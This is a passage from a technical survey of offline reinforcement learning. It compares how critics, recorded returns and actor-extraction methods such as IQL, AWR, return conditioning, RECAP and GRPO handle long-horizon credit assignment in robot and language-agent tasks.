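"Take" is still worth 2. SARSA joins the two pieces, so its value for "invest" is above zero, but it averages in all the recorded decisions to quit, so "take" still has the higher value. The last two critics assume better choices in s1 and s2 and give "invest" the higher value. Offline RL researchers call joining pieces this way "stitching". The actor needs no special mechanism for it, because the data contain every action on the new route and weighted regression can copy them one at a time.

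Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. At each step, the agent had a 25% chance of landing in a random state. The data contained one optimal trajectory and 99 with random actions. When the critic estimated the behaviour policy's values, they faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 estimated values close to the true optimal ones and produced a much better policy.

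The effect was larger in the Ant Maze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The recordings for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal routes. Three of the methods compared train the actor by exponentially weighted imitation but use different critics. On the four medium and large mazes, one-step RL scored a total of 0.3 out of a possible 400, AWAC 1.7 and IQL 228.3. On nine locomotion datasets, many of which contain near-optimal trajectories, one-step RL scored 684.6 in total and IQL 692.4.

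This is good evidence that the critic accounts for the difference in results when the data contain only pieces of a solution, although the methods also differed in some other settings. AWAC's result is a reason for caution, because its critic can in principle carry rewards back just as far as IQL's but evidently didn't in the larger mazes.

### How much the recorded trajectory does

The original AWR uses both returns and a bootstrapped critic for long-term credit assignment, although a common simplification attributes it to the critic alone in all these methods. Peng and colleagues prefer to blend returns and value estimates using TD(λ) with λ = 0.95, bootstrapped from the previous training round's value function. Their critic estimates an average value over the policies that produced the stored data.

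Descriptions of AWR often cover only one end of this range. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes AWR as using Monte Carlo advantages, while Kostrikov and colleagues cite it as a method that trains a SARSA critic.

If we expand the recursive formula for TD(λ), a reward k steps later appears with the factor (γλ)ᵏ. Its full discounted value has the factor γᵏ, so the recorded trajectory directly supplies a fraction λᵏ of that value, and value estimates supply the rest. With λ = 0.95, the direct fraction is 60% for a reward 10 steps away, 8% at 50 steps and 0.6% at 100 steps.

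Even in AWR, credit over very long delays depends mostly on value estimates. But in long episodes, a target uses an average of 20 recorded steps before it switches to an estimate, so credit passes through far fewer estimates than in one-step TD. With plain returns, the target comes entirely from the recorded rewards, and V is only the baseline that AWR subtracts.

In IQL, only the immediate reward enters the critic's target directly. Later rewards reach it through V(s′), one transition at a time. The actor's weight uses the learned Q and V rather than recorded returns, so nearly all long-term credit assignment happens in the bootstrapped critic. Bootstrapping lets the critic combine parts of different trajectories, but linking an action to a distant reward then depends on a long chain of accurate estimates.

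### Errors accumulate along the chain

Suppose that each estimate ends up slightly too high relative to its target, by an amount ε. The estimate one step earlier inherits this error, discounted by γ, and adds its own. An estimate that is k backups from the end is therefore too high by

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

With γ = 1, the error after k backups is kε. For a chain of 4,096 steps and ε = 0.01, the value estimate at the first step is off by about 41. With 64-step returns and the same error per backup, the chain has only 64 links and the error is 0.64. These totals assume a consistent bias, since random errors can partly cancel.

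The value horizon is the number of backups the critic has to chain together. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested its effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a task called combination-lock. The task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a fixed random order, with two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting.

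The experiment compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN, which learns Q with a neural network and picks the action with the highest value. DQN has no separate actor, so the test isolates the critic. Both versions had data that covered all the states evenly. In the 64-step data, each segment contained either only correct actions or only wrong ones, so a segment that began with a correct action always had the return of optimal play. This removes the usual disadvantage of n-step returns, which is that the recorded actions inside a segment may be poor.

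As the chain became longer, the success rate of one-step learning fell faster than that of 64-step learning. The two had similar TD errors, but the value estimates from one-step learning were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. A low TD error means only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other, which is possible even when they are all wrong.

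The task is also hardest where the errors are largest. In the first state, a wrong action adds only one step, so the critic has to distinguish two values that differ by 1 when both are in the hundreds or thousands. An actor trained on such a critic would have the same problem, since its regression weights depend on small differences in value between actions.

Park and colleagues tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks for the one-step method. None of these helped much, while 64-step learning did far better with the default network. They acknowledge that some untested combination, such as a much larger network with a very low learning rate, might still work. The experiment shows that one-step learning scales badly with distance, but doesn't prove that one-step learning has to fail.

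### Robot tasks with a billion transitions

To test whether more data would solve the problem, Park and colleagues generated up to one billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task a robot arm arranges eight cubes, in another a humanoid walks through a giant maze, and in the other two a robot arm has to find the right combination of button presses to solve a puzzle. In each task the agent has to reach a given goal and gets a reward only for reaching it.

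The most informative comparison uses SAC+BC, an actor-critic method with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Park and colleagues trained it with one-step targets and with n-step targets, using the same network sizes but tuning the penalty separately. For the puzzles, n was 25. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Transitions | 20 buttons, one-step | 20 buttons, n-step | 24 buttons, one-step | 24 buttons, n-step |
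| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 16 | 36 |

The one-step version hardly improved with a thousand times more data. On the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions, it reached one of the five test goals 79% of the time and never reached the other four. The n-step version reached all five, with success rates between 52% and 96%. In the humanoid maze with 100 million transitions, 50-step targets raised the success rate from 36% to 91%.

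But n-step returns were worse with only one million transitions, and on the eight-cube task both versions scored zero at every size. Methods that shortened the policy horizon made some progress on that task, so the critic isn't the only obstacle. Park and colleagues note that n-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within each recorded segment.

IQL did no better than one-step SAC+BC on the puzzles. With a billion transitions, it succeeded 19% of the time on puzzles with 20 buttons and 12% on those with 24. In these runs its actor followed the gradient of Q plus an imitation term, because Park and colleagues had found this scaled better than AWR. The results are therefore evidence about long chains in the critic, but they don't test weighted regression.

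The experiments also suggest that a critic does not always need to estimate the value of the best action. In Park and colleagues' hierarchical method, a SARSA critic with n-step targets matched or beat IQL critics. The method samples several subgoals and picks the one with the highest value, so it can improve on the recorded behaviour even though its critic only estimates the value of that behaviour.

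### What short segments can leave out

Shortening the horizon can also remove information that the learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) studies learners that see the data only as segments of a fixed length H. In one example, the agent first chooses L or R, then walks down a long corridor with no further choices. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it chose L and 0 if it chose R. If every segment starts after the choice and nothing visible in it reveals which action the agent chose, the learner can't tell that L is better, even with infinite data.

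In another construction, a "greedy" action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking it even once leads to a large penalty at the end, after the segment has stopped. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, a policy that is always greedy appears to have a return of 11, but its true return is −89. A policy that is never greedy gets 0.

Both results are correct for the learners they describe, but they don't apply to every method that uses short segments. The n-step targets in the robot experiments end with γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ), which estimates all the rewards after the segment. Without this term, the two-step return in the three-state example is 0 for "invest" and 2 for "take". The three sweeps included it, so single transitions were enough to compute that "invest" is worth 8.1.

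Bootstrapping can carry a later reward back to an early decision only if the data include the transition where the agent made that decision and the later states show what it chose. A robot that receives only its current camera image can fail the second condition even if its data are not cut into segments. If the corridor looks the same after L and R, a critic given only the current image must assign the same value in both cases, and bootstrapping then passes that value back to both choices.

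## Weights that do not come from a bootstrapped critic, and how reliable critics are in language agents

A bootstrapped critic depends on a long chain of accurate estimates, so many methods compute the actor's training signal another way. The simplest method uses the recorded return as the signal.

### Copying the episodes that went well

Reward-weighted regression uses the observed return R this way, in its weight exp(R/β). Filtered imitation is cruder. It gives every action in the episodes with the highest returns a weight of 1, and all other actions a weight of 0. In the three-state example, the best eighth of the 800 episodes are the 100 lucky ones. An actor that copies only those learns, without a critic, to always invest and continue, which is optimal.

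Return conditioning keeps all the episodes. The actor receives the return as an extra input and learns by ordinary imitation to predict which action came before that return. After training, the user inputs a high return, and the actor takes the actions that usually preceded one. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which also takes the history of the episode as input. *RvS* (2021) puts return-conditioned and goal-conditioned methods in a common framework.

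Return conditioning has no explicit weight, but it still reweights the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the actor learns

π(a|s, R) = μ(a|s) · P(R|s, a) / P(R|s)

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same expression for continuous returns and calls it an importance-weighted behaviour policy. It has the same form as the solution behind AWR, but weights the behaviour policy by P(R|s, a)/P(R|s) instead of exp(A/β)/Z(s). If we condition on a return of 8.1 in s0, "invest" gets probability 0.5 × 0.25/0.125 = 1.

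### Luck that the actor cannot copy

These methods do well in the three-state example because the only randomness comes from the old policy's choice of actions, and the actor can learn to stop choosing at random. If the environment itself is random, the actor can copy the action from a lucky episode but may not get the same outcome.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The other gamble never returns exactly 1. Among the episodes with a return of 1, two thirds therefore contain the safe action and one third the first gamble. An actor conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions and gets ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Filtered imitation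 has the same fault, because the filter removes the episodes in which the gamble lost.

Conditioning the actor on a different return doesn't always help either. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99%. Both actions produce equally many successes in the data, so an actor conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each half the time. Reward-weighted regression favours the bad action at every β, as in the earlier slot-machine example.

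Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that return conditioning falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of episodes that reach the requested return, and H is the length of an episode. The bound also assumes that the requested return is reduced by each reward the agent receives. When ε is zero, the actor achieves the requested return, provided the data contain episodes that reach it. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for offline learning are nearly deterministic, which hides the problem.

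ESPER sorts trajectories into groups so that a trajectory's group is independent of the environment's randomness. The actor then conditions on the group's average return, which is much closer to a value than a single return is. On the gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02, while ESPER and CQL, a value-based method, both scored 1. In Connect Four against a random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, the Decision Transformer 0.80 and CQL 0.61. So although a learned value removes the bias in principle, a poorly learned one can still do worse than recorded returns.

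### Routes that no episode followed

The other weakness is in stitching together parts of different episodes. In the separated data from the previous section, every episode that contains "invest" has a return of zero, and the best recorded return from s0 is 2, from "take". Filtered imitation therefore copies "take", and so does an actor conditioned on a return of 2. If we condition on 8.1 instead, the formula divides zero by zero, and a real network has to extrapolate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

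Complete good episodes may also be present but extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with episodes of H steps, in which the actor prefers the better first action only when the requested return is above H/2. The chance of recording any particular return that high is at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for a 20-step episode. Filtered imitation scales similarly, whereas a bootstrapped critic only needs each transition to appear in the data.

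### Robots that take the advantage as an input

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) conditions a robot policy on a learned advantage instead of a recorded return. The policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso through a training method called RECAP.

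The reward is −1 per step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure, so the value of a state in a successful episode is minus the number of steps remaining. The critic learns these values by predicting recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues describe this method as less optimal than a Q-function that can learn from other policies' data, but simple and highly reliable.

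When the robot practises a specific task, the advantage is the sum of the next 50 rewards, plus the critic's value 50 steps later, minus the critic's current value. As long as the episode continues, the advantage is positive when the robot gets more than 50 steps closer to finishing during those 50 steps. As with any n-step target, luck after that point affects the estimate less. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues use the whole episode's return minus the current value, which is noisier but needs only one call to the critic.

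RECAP then reduces the advantage to a single bit. The actor's input contains the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. About 40% of the robot's own attempts usually exceed the threshold, or about 10% on a laundry task where the aim was greater speed. Human corrections count as positive whatever happens afterwards. The actor trains on all the data by imitation and gets the "positive" input when it is deployed.

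The bit can't show how much better an action is. In the three-state example with a threshold of zero, "invest" in s0 and "continue" in s2 are both marked positive, although their advantages are 0.0125 and 5. The threshold is also the same for every state in a task. If we set it to 1, about 21% of the recorded steps are marked positive, but both actions in s0 are marked negative, so the bit no longer distinguishes investing from taking.

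RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and varied laundry, compared with a version that had not practised on the robot. On the simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues also trained policies by AWR and a form of PPO on the same robot data. AWR had a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies, and RECAP had by far the most successful completions per hour. They argue that AWR wastes data by giving much of it very little weight. The comparison covers only one task. The AWR policy also started from a model pre-trained without advantage inputs, so the choice between weighting by advantage and conditioning on it may not explain the whole difference.

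### Predicting progress directly

An advantage over a short interval is a small difference between two large estimates. Suppose a task takes 5,000 steps, so 50 steps make about 1% of the total progress. If the two estimates of progress have independent errors of 2 percentage points each, their difference has an error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the progress made in those 50 steps.

*$\chi_0$* (Yu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), which trains robots to fold and hang clothes, makes this objection to RECAP's approach. It adds that similar images can occur at different points in a long task, so an image may not be enough for a critic to assign the right value. Its model takes two images and the current stage of the task, which people labelled by hand, and directly predicts how much progress the robot made between the images. As in RECAP, a threshold turns the prediction into a bit.

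Yu and colleagues compared this "stage advantage" with their own implementation of RECAP's 50-step difference. The stage advantage was smoother over time and led to better performance on two garment tasks, with fewer retries on the longer one. The robot results are better evidence than the smoothness, because a smooth signal can still be wrong, but they come from only ten trials per type of garment.

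The stage advantage is also easier to estimate, because it measures only whether an action advances the current stage, and people have already decided which stages lead to the goal. They have therefore done part of the long-term credit assignment that the critic would otherwise do. But an action that finishes flattening a shirt quickly and leaves it badly placed for folding could still get a high score.

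### One score for a whole attempt

In each turn, a language agent writes a message, such as a search query or a tool call, and the environment responds. Each message consists of many tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Often the only reward comes at the end of the task.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes advantages without a critic. It samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an attempt gets the result as its advantage. The actor's loss is still a sum over single tokens, as in PPO.

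Suppose a group contains eight episodes of the three-state example in the usual proportions, and we skip the division. The average return is 2.0125. All three actions in the lucky episode score +6.0875. The episode "invest, continue, quit" scores −2.0125, so it pushes down the probability of "continue" in s1, although that action's advantage is +2.25. The score is very noisy for any one action but correct on average. For example, the average score of "invest" over the group is +0.0125, exactly its advantage.

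GRPO doesn't favour gambles the way return conditioning does. Apart from the division by the group's standard deviation, its multiplier is proportional to the return, so a gamble's losses count fully against it. GRPO can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the scores are zero.

In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) compare this coarse signal with a finer one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by calling the programming interfaces of simulated apps. GRPO, which uses the coarse signal, raised the share of standard test tasks completed from 23.8% to 42.9%, and their method raised it to 45.6%. Their method has another language model compare successful and failed attempts, then gives up to twice the weight to tokens where this comparison would most change the actor's predictions.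 The extra 2.7 points are weak evidence that the finer signal helps, because they come from single training runs that also differed in another penalty. The weights never change the sign of a score, so a good action in a failed attempt still becomes less likely.

*RELACE* (2026) assigns credit in hindsight by using a frozen copy of the policy to calculate the recorded action's probability twice, first from the original context and then with information about the outcome added. If these probabilities were exact, the ratio of the second to the first would equal P(R|s, a)/P(R|s) by Bayes' rule, which is the same factor that return conditioning applies. *RELACE* uses the estimated ratio to supplement the group score, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the language model can reason backwards from an outcome.

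### Values for turns and tokens

PPO instead trains a critic, usually one that predicts a value for every token. Newer methods treat turns separately from tokens. *VETTA* (2026), for example, uses one network with two outputs, one predicting the return before each turn and the other predicting it before each token. The actor's weight combines the two resulting advantages.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 2,048 attempts by one search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in a critic's values within an attempt. These values are the critic's predictions, which may be wrong, but actual values plausibly also change most between turns, because that is when the agent receives new information.

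Their method first passes credit from turn to turn and then divides it among the tokens, keeping each turn's average fixed. Passing credit by turn rather than by token matters for methods that blend estimates with a factor λ, as TD(λ) does. With λ = 0.99 and turns of 300 tokens, a change in value ten turns later is weighted by about 10⁻¹³ if λ applies to every token, but by 0.90 if it applies to every turn. If λ applies to every token, credit for that change has to come through the critic's intermediate estimates.

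*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports a trade-off between PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which uses group scores instead. On long tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed abruptly. PPO was more stable but improved more slowly, because its critic took a long time to become reliable.

### Critics that predict well and rank badly

An actor needs more from a critic than accurate predictions of return. A critic can learn that one task is easier than another without knowing which action is better in either. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, October 2026) tested return prediction and action comparison separately, using PPO critics on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

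They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and completed the task several times after each one. They used the average return after each action as its reference value. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the reference values did. Random guessing would be right half the time. They divided the stopping points into three equal groups by how many steps remained.

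The critic predicted returns less accurately for decisions farther from the end. Its rankings of actions deteriorated more, and for the most distant third of decisions their accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing. Ranking accuracy improved during training, but not steadily. The decline with distance is the clearest direct evidence that a critic can lose long-term credit while still predicting returns to some extent. However, the reference values are also noisy, and noise matters more when two actions differ only slightly, so some of the apparent decline may come from the reference values.

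Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Its training target is the observed success or failure, so it doesn't bootstrap. The actor gets credit for increases in this probability, summed over later steps with decreasing weights, in addition to the usual advantage. SCALE reduces this extra credit when the predictions of success are unreliable. The success rates, in percent, were:

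| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| SCALE | 93.4 | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.8 |

A critic isn't always a better source of credit than group scores in long tasks. An ordinary critic did worse than group scores with the smaller model and only slightly better with the larger one. But on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the larger model reached 24.0% with PPO, which uses a critic, and 49.1% with GRPO, which uses group scores.

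SCALE's scores also depend on the number of steps over which it adds up changes in predicted success. Using only the change over the next step lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a function-calling test from 51.75 to 39.75. On AppWorld, the score fell from 49.12 to 31.14.

### The cost of using only rollouts

We could avoid the critic by completing the task many times after each action, as Liu and colleagues did for their reference values. Li (2025) argues in *The Variance of Thought* that the compute this takes can grow exponentially with the number of decisions remaining.

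The argument uses a chain of decisions in which any wrong choice leads to a reward of 0 and a full set of correct choices leads to 1. Let p be the probability that the policy makes the current choice correctly, and P the probability that it makes all the later ones correctly. The correct action then has a value of P and an advantage of (1 − p)P. Each rollout after it returns only 1 or 0, so when P is small, almost every rollout returns 0. To make the advantage as large as the typical error in its estimate, we need about

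n = 1 / ((1 − p)²P)

rollouts. If every choice is correct with probability 0.9, this is about 19,000 rollouts with 50 decisions remaining and 3.8 million with 100. Starting all the rollouts from the decision itself doesn't remove the cost, because each one still has to get through the remaining decisions.

Bootstrapping avoids this because the value of a state in the chain is p times the value of the next state, and the critic can learn each p locally. But the critic's errors must be small relative to the value. With 50 decisions remaining, the advantage is only about 0.0005, so a critic with typical errors of 0.01 can't rank the actions even though its predictions look accurate. Li therefore suggests training critics to predict the logarithm of the value and expects them to do best on long tasks, a prediction that still needs testing.

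The chain is a harsh case because a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail. An agent that can correct its mistakes has a larger P and needs fewer rollouts. This is still why neither more sampling nor an ordinary critic is an easy solution for early decisions.

All the methods in this section use observed outcomes, but they do so in different places:

| Method | Where credit is computed | Does it depend on observed outcomes? |
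| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-weighted regression, filtered imitation | recorded return | yes, directly |
| Return conditioning | recorded return, as an input to the actor | yes, directly |
| RECAP | critic fitted to recorded returns, then a threshold | yes, except for labels that are always positive, such as those on human corrections |
| Stage advantage in χ₀ | model that compares two images within a stage | yes, on the later image, but not on final success |
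| GRPO | comparison of final rewards within a group | yes, directly |
| PPO with token or turn values | learned critic and recorded rewards | yes, directly and through the critic |
| SCALE | return critic and predicted probability of success | yes, directly and through both predictions |

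## What long-horizon difficulty remains in the actor

When we used the same actor loss with three different critics, the difference in horizon came entirely from the critics' outputs. To test whether the critic does all the long-term credit assignment, we also need to keep the critic fixed and change how the actor learns from it. If the actor only had to read actions off the critic's outputs, this change should make little difference.

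### One critic, three ways to train an actor

Researchers call the step that turns a learned value function into a policy "policy extraction". In 2024, Park and colleagues compared three extraction methods, using critics whose training doesn't involve the actor. One method was AWR. Another, DDPG+BC, maximises

Q(s, a_π) + c · log π(a|s)

where a_π is the actor's own average action in s, a is the recorded action and c sets the strength of imitation. The gradient of the first term passes through the critic, so the actor learns in which direction a small change to its action would raise Q. The remaining method trains an actor by plain imitation, samples N actions from it in each state and takes the one with the highest Q.

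The experiment used eight simulated environments with two critics each, and varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor separately. If extra data for the critic doesn't raise the score but extra data for the actor does, the actor is the bottleneck. The full experiment took 15,488 training runs, with the extraction setting tuned separately for each combination of data sizes.

DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting one near-tie. These are some of the scores, averaged over all the data sizes:

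| Environment | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of N samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large ant maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm with camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

For the walking robot, changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing the critic hardly affected it. AWR was failing to use information the critic already contained. In the ant maze, where rewards are rare and the recorded trajectories are long and poor, every extraction method scored zero with the SARSA critic. The critic was the main obstacle there, which agrees with Kostrikov and colleagues' results.

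A good critic isn't enough to produce a good policy, but the performance gap between AWR and DDPG+BC doesn't measure long-horizon difficulty. The gap was largest on locomotion tasks with exploratory data, and the quality of the recorded actions may explain it better than the delay before a reward.

### How weighted regression loses information

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weaker results. The first is that AWR stays within the range of the recorded actions. Its ideal solution, π*, gives zero probability to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an actor that outputs a bell curve centres it on a weighted average of recorded actions. Suppose the recorded actions in some state lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but Q keeps rising until the action reaches 1. No choice of β can move AWR's average action above 0.5,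 whereas DDPG+BC can follow the slope towards 1. This limit also protects the actor, because the high values near 1 might be errors in the critic.

The second reason is that a few large weights can dominate training. One action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 actions with a weight of e². A common measure of a weighted dataset's effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the three-state example with β = 1 and the coin-tossing critic, this gives 139 effective samples from 1,400 recorded steps. With so few, the actor can easily overfit. In a maze task with 100,000 transitions, Park and colleagues found severe overfitting when they set β to about 0.33.

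Large weights also magnify the critic's errors. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) works out the effect for normally distributed errors. If the errors in the advantage have mean m and standard deviation σ, the average weight is the correct weight multiplied by

exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²))

With β = 0.05, m = 0 and σ = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. This factor cancels if the errors are equally large for every action in a state. But an action with this much uncertainty gets on average 7.4 times the weight of an equally good action whose advantage is known exactly, unless a cap on the weights prevents it. Lowering β therefore makes the actor follow both the critic's ranking and its noise more closely.

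The third reason is that AWR's weights are always positive, so an expressive network can memorise every recorded action if each state appears only once in the data, as Kozakowski and colleagues prove.

Even if the critic and the fit are both perfect, π* can still favor a bad action that is common in the data. Suppose a good action makes up 1% of the recorded actions in a state and a bad one makes up the other 99%. π* gives the good action a probability above one half only if its advantage exceeds the bad action's by more than β ln 99, or about 4.6β. *CAWR* (2025) calls this over-conservatism and traces it to datasets in which poor actions greatly outnumber good ones.

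None of these problems requires a delayed reward, though small advantages like the +0.0125 for "invest" are the easiest to lose.

### Getting more out of the same critic

Later work confirms that the extraction method matters, but it doesn't support abandoning supervised losses. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, gave several methods the same IQL value functions on 26 robot tasks with rare rewards. The earlier supervised methods, including a version of AWR, performed poorly compared with strong methods that optimise the critic's value more directly. The gap was especially large on difficult long tasks, such as a nine-button puzzle. These results are closer to evidence of a long-horizon problem than the walking results are, although the actors also had to output several consecutive actions at once, which makes imitation harder.

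They also tested actors that, like RECAP's, take the advantage as an input, but as a continuous number rather than one bit. This input had little effect on the actors. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training gradient. Changing the requested advantage from a low to a high value for the state altered the action less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the actor generates it.

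Zhou and Levine trace part of this difficulty to the data, which typically contain only one action for each state. The actor therefore gets no examples of how the action should change when only the advantage changes. Their method, Advantage Guidance, samples extra actions from an imitation policy, scores them with the critic and trains the actor on them too. At run time, it compares the actor's predictions for a high and a low advantage and shifts the action in the direction of the difference.

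Advantage Guidance outperformed the earlier methods overall, including those that optimise the critic's value more directly. Yet its target is π*, the same solution AWR is trained to fit. This suggests that much of AWR's difficulty comes from fitting that solution with one recorded action per state, rather than from supervised learning itself.

Another way around the limit is to change the actions the actor copies. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights but replaces each recorded action with an improved one nearby. The actor can then choose better actions than those in the data without moving far from them.

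AWR still has practical advantages. *SMAC* (2026) used it to continue training policies that had first learned from recorded data. Training was stable but generally less efficient than with methods that optimise the actor's own actions against the critic. Amin and colleagues point out that ordinary policy gradients are hard to apply to large robot policies that generate actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. These policies don't readily provide the action probabilities that policy gradients need.

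The most favourable recent result for AWR comes from *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026). It compared AWR with *OGPO* (2026), which combines a learned Q with PPO-style updates, and with a simpler method that fine-tunes on successful attempts and has a critic choose among sampled actions. All three were effective, and AWR and OGPO generally beat the simpler method. AWR may do well here because a capable pre-trained robot policy already produces many good actions, so staying within the range of recorded actions hurts performance less than it does with exploratory data.

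Park and colleagues' advice never to use AWR therefore now looks too strong, but their broader point has held up better. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a new kind of critic, also concludes that a critic's accuracy doesn't fully predict performance, partly because performance depends on how the actor is extracted.

### States that the recordings miss

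An actor can fit its training data well and still fail in states it reaches by its own actions. Park and colleagues measured this on six tasks by comparing the actor's choices with those of an expert policy. They trained an IQL agent on recorded data, then let it keep learning from its own attempts. In many environments, the actor's error hardly changed on the recorded states, including states held out from training, but fell on the states it visited while acting. The error on those visited states was the best predictor of performance.

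The actor is more likely to leave familiar states in a longer task. If it has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. A better critic helps only if training uses the critic's values to improve the actor's actions in unfamiliar states.

In another test, Park and colleagues left both trained networks unchanged and adjusted each action while the agent was running:

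a ← a + η ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here η is the size of the adjustment and ∇ₐQ is the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest. This adjustment improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a lot. The critic contained useful information about these states that training had not transferred to the actor.

### The policy horizon

Even with a perfect critic, the actor still has to learn which action to take in each state. In a long task, the right action may depend on something far away. The policy horizon is the distance ahead that the actor's mapping from states to actions must reflect.

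An agent navigating a maze might receive its goal as an extra input. When the goal is five steps away, the direction to it often determines the right action, but at 500 steps the right action depends on the walls in between, and moving the goal to the other side of a wall may reverse it. Our three-state example doesn't show this difficulty because an actor can store one choice for each state.

A hierarchical policy shortens the policy horizon by dividing the choice in two. One network chooses a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and another chooses an action that leads towards the subgoal. In their 2025 experiments with up to a billion transitions, Park and colleagues compared ordinary "flat" imitation with hierarchical imitation. Neither method used a critic, so a better value estimate can't explain the difference. The table also includes methods that do use a critic. It gives success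 rates, in percent, with a billion transitions:

| Method | Which horizon it shortens | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Eight cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat imitation | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC, one-step | neither | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| SAC+BC, n-step | value | 71 | 36 | 0 |
| SHARSA | both | 96 | 71 | 21 |

SHARSA, the hierarchical method mentioned earlier, uses a critic to choose among sampled subgoals. On the puzzles, shortening the critic's chain of estimates helped far more than hierarchical imitation did. With eight cubes, only the hierarchical policies succeeded. Most of their success came from one of the five test arrangements, which hierarchical imitation completed 84% of the time.

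The cube result is good evidence of a long-horizon difficulty outside the critic, but it doesn't show what the difficulty is. Park and colleagues suggest that the map from distant goals to actions is too complex to learn easily, though they didn't test this separately. Alternatively, the recorded actions may have too little connection with distant goals for the actor to learn from them.

### Learning from distant goals

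Zhou, Dong and Kao (October 2026) tested this second possibility in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Recordings of robots often don't include a goal. A standard solution, called hindsight relabelling, treats a later state from the same recording as the goal of the earlier action. The training horizon is how much later that state comes.

An agent that has to reach distant goals normally also trains on distant goals, so when it fails, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the length of the task or what it learned in training. Zhou and colleagues separated the two with an oracle, a program that supplied ideal subgoals at a fixed distance during testing, so the actor only had to reach the next nearby subgoal. They varied the training horizon while keeping the test task and the subgoal distance the same.

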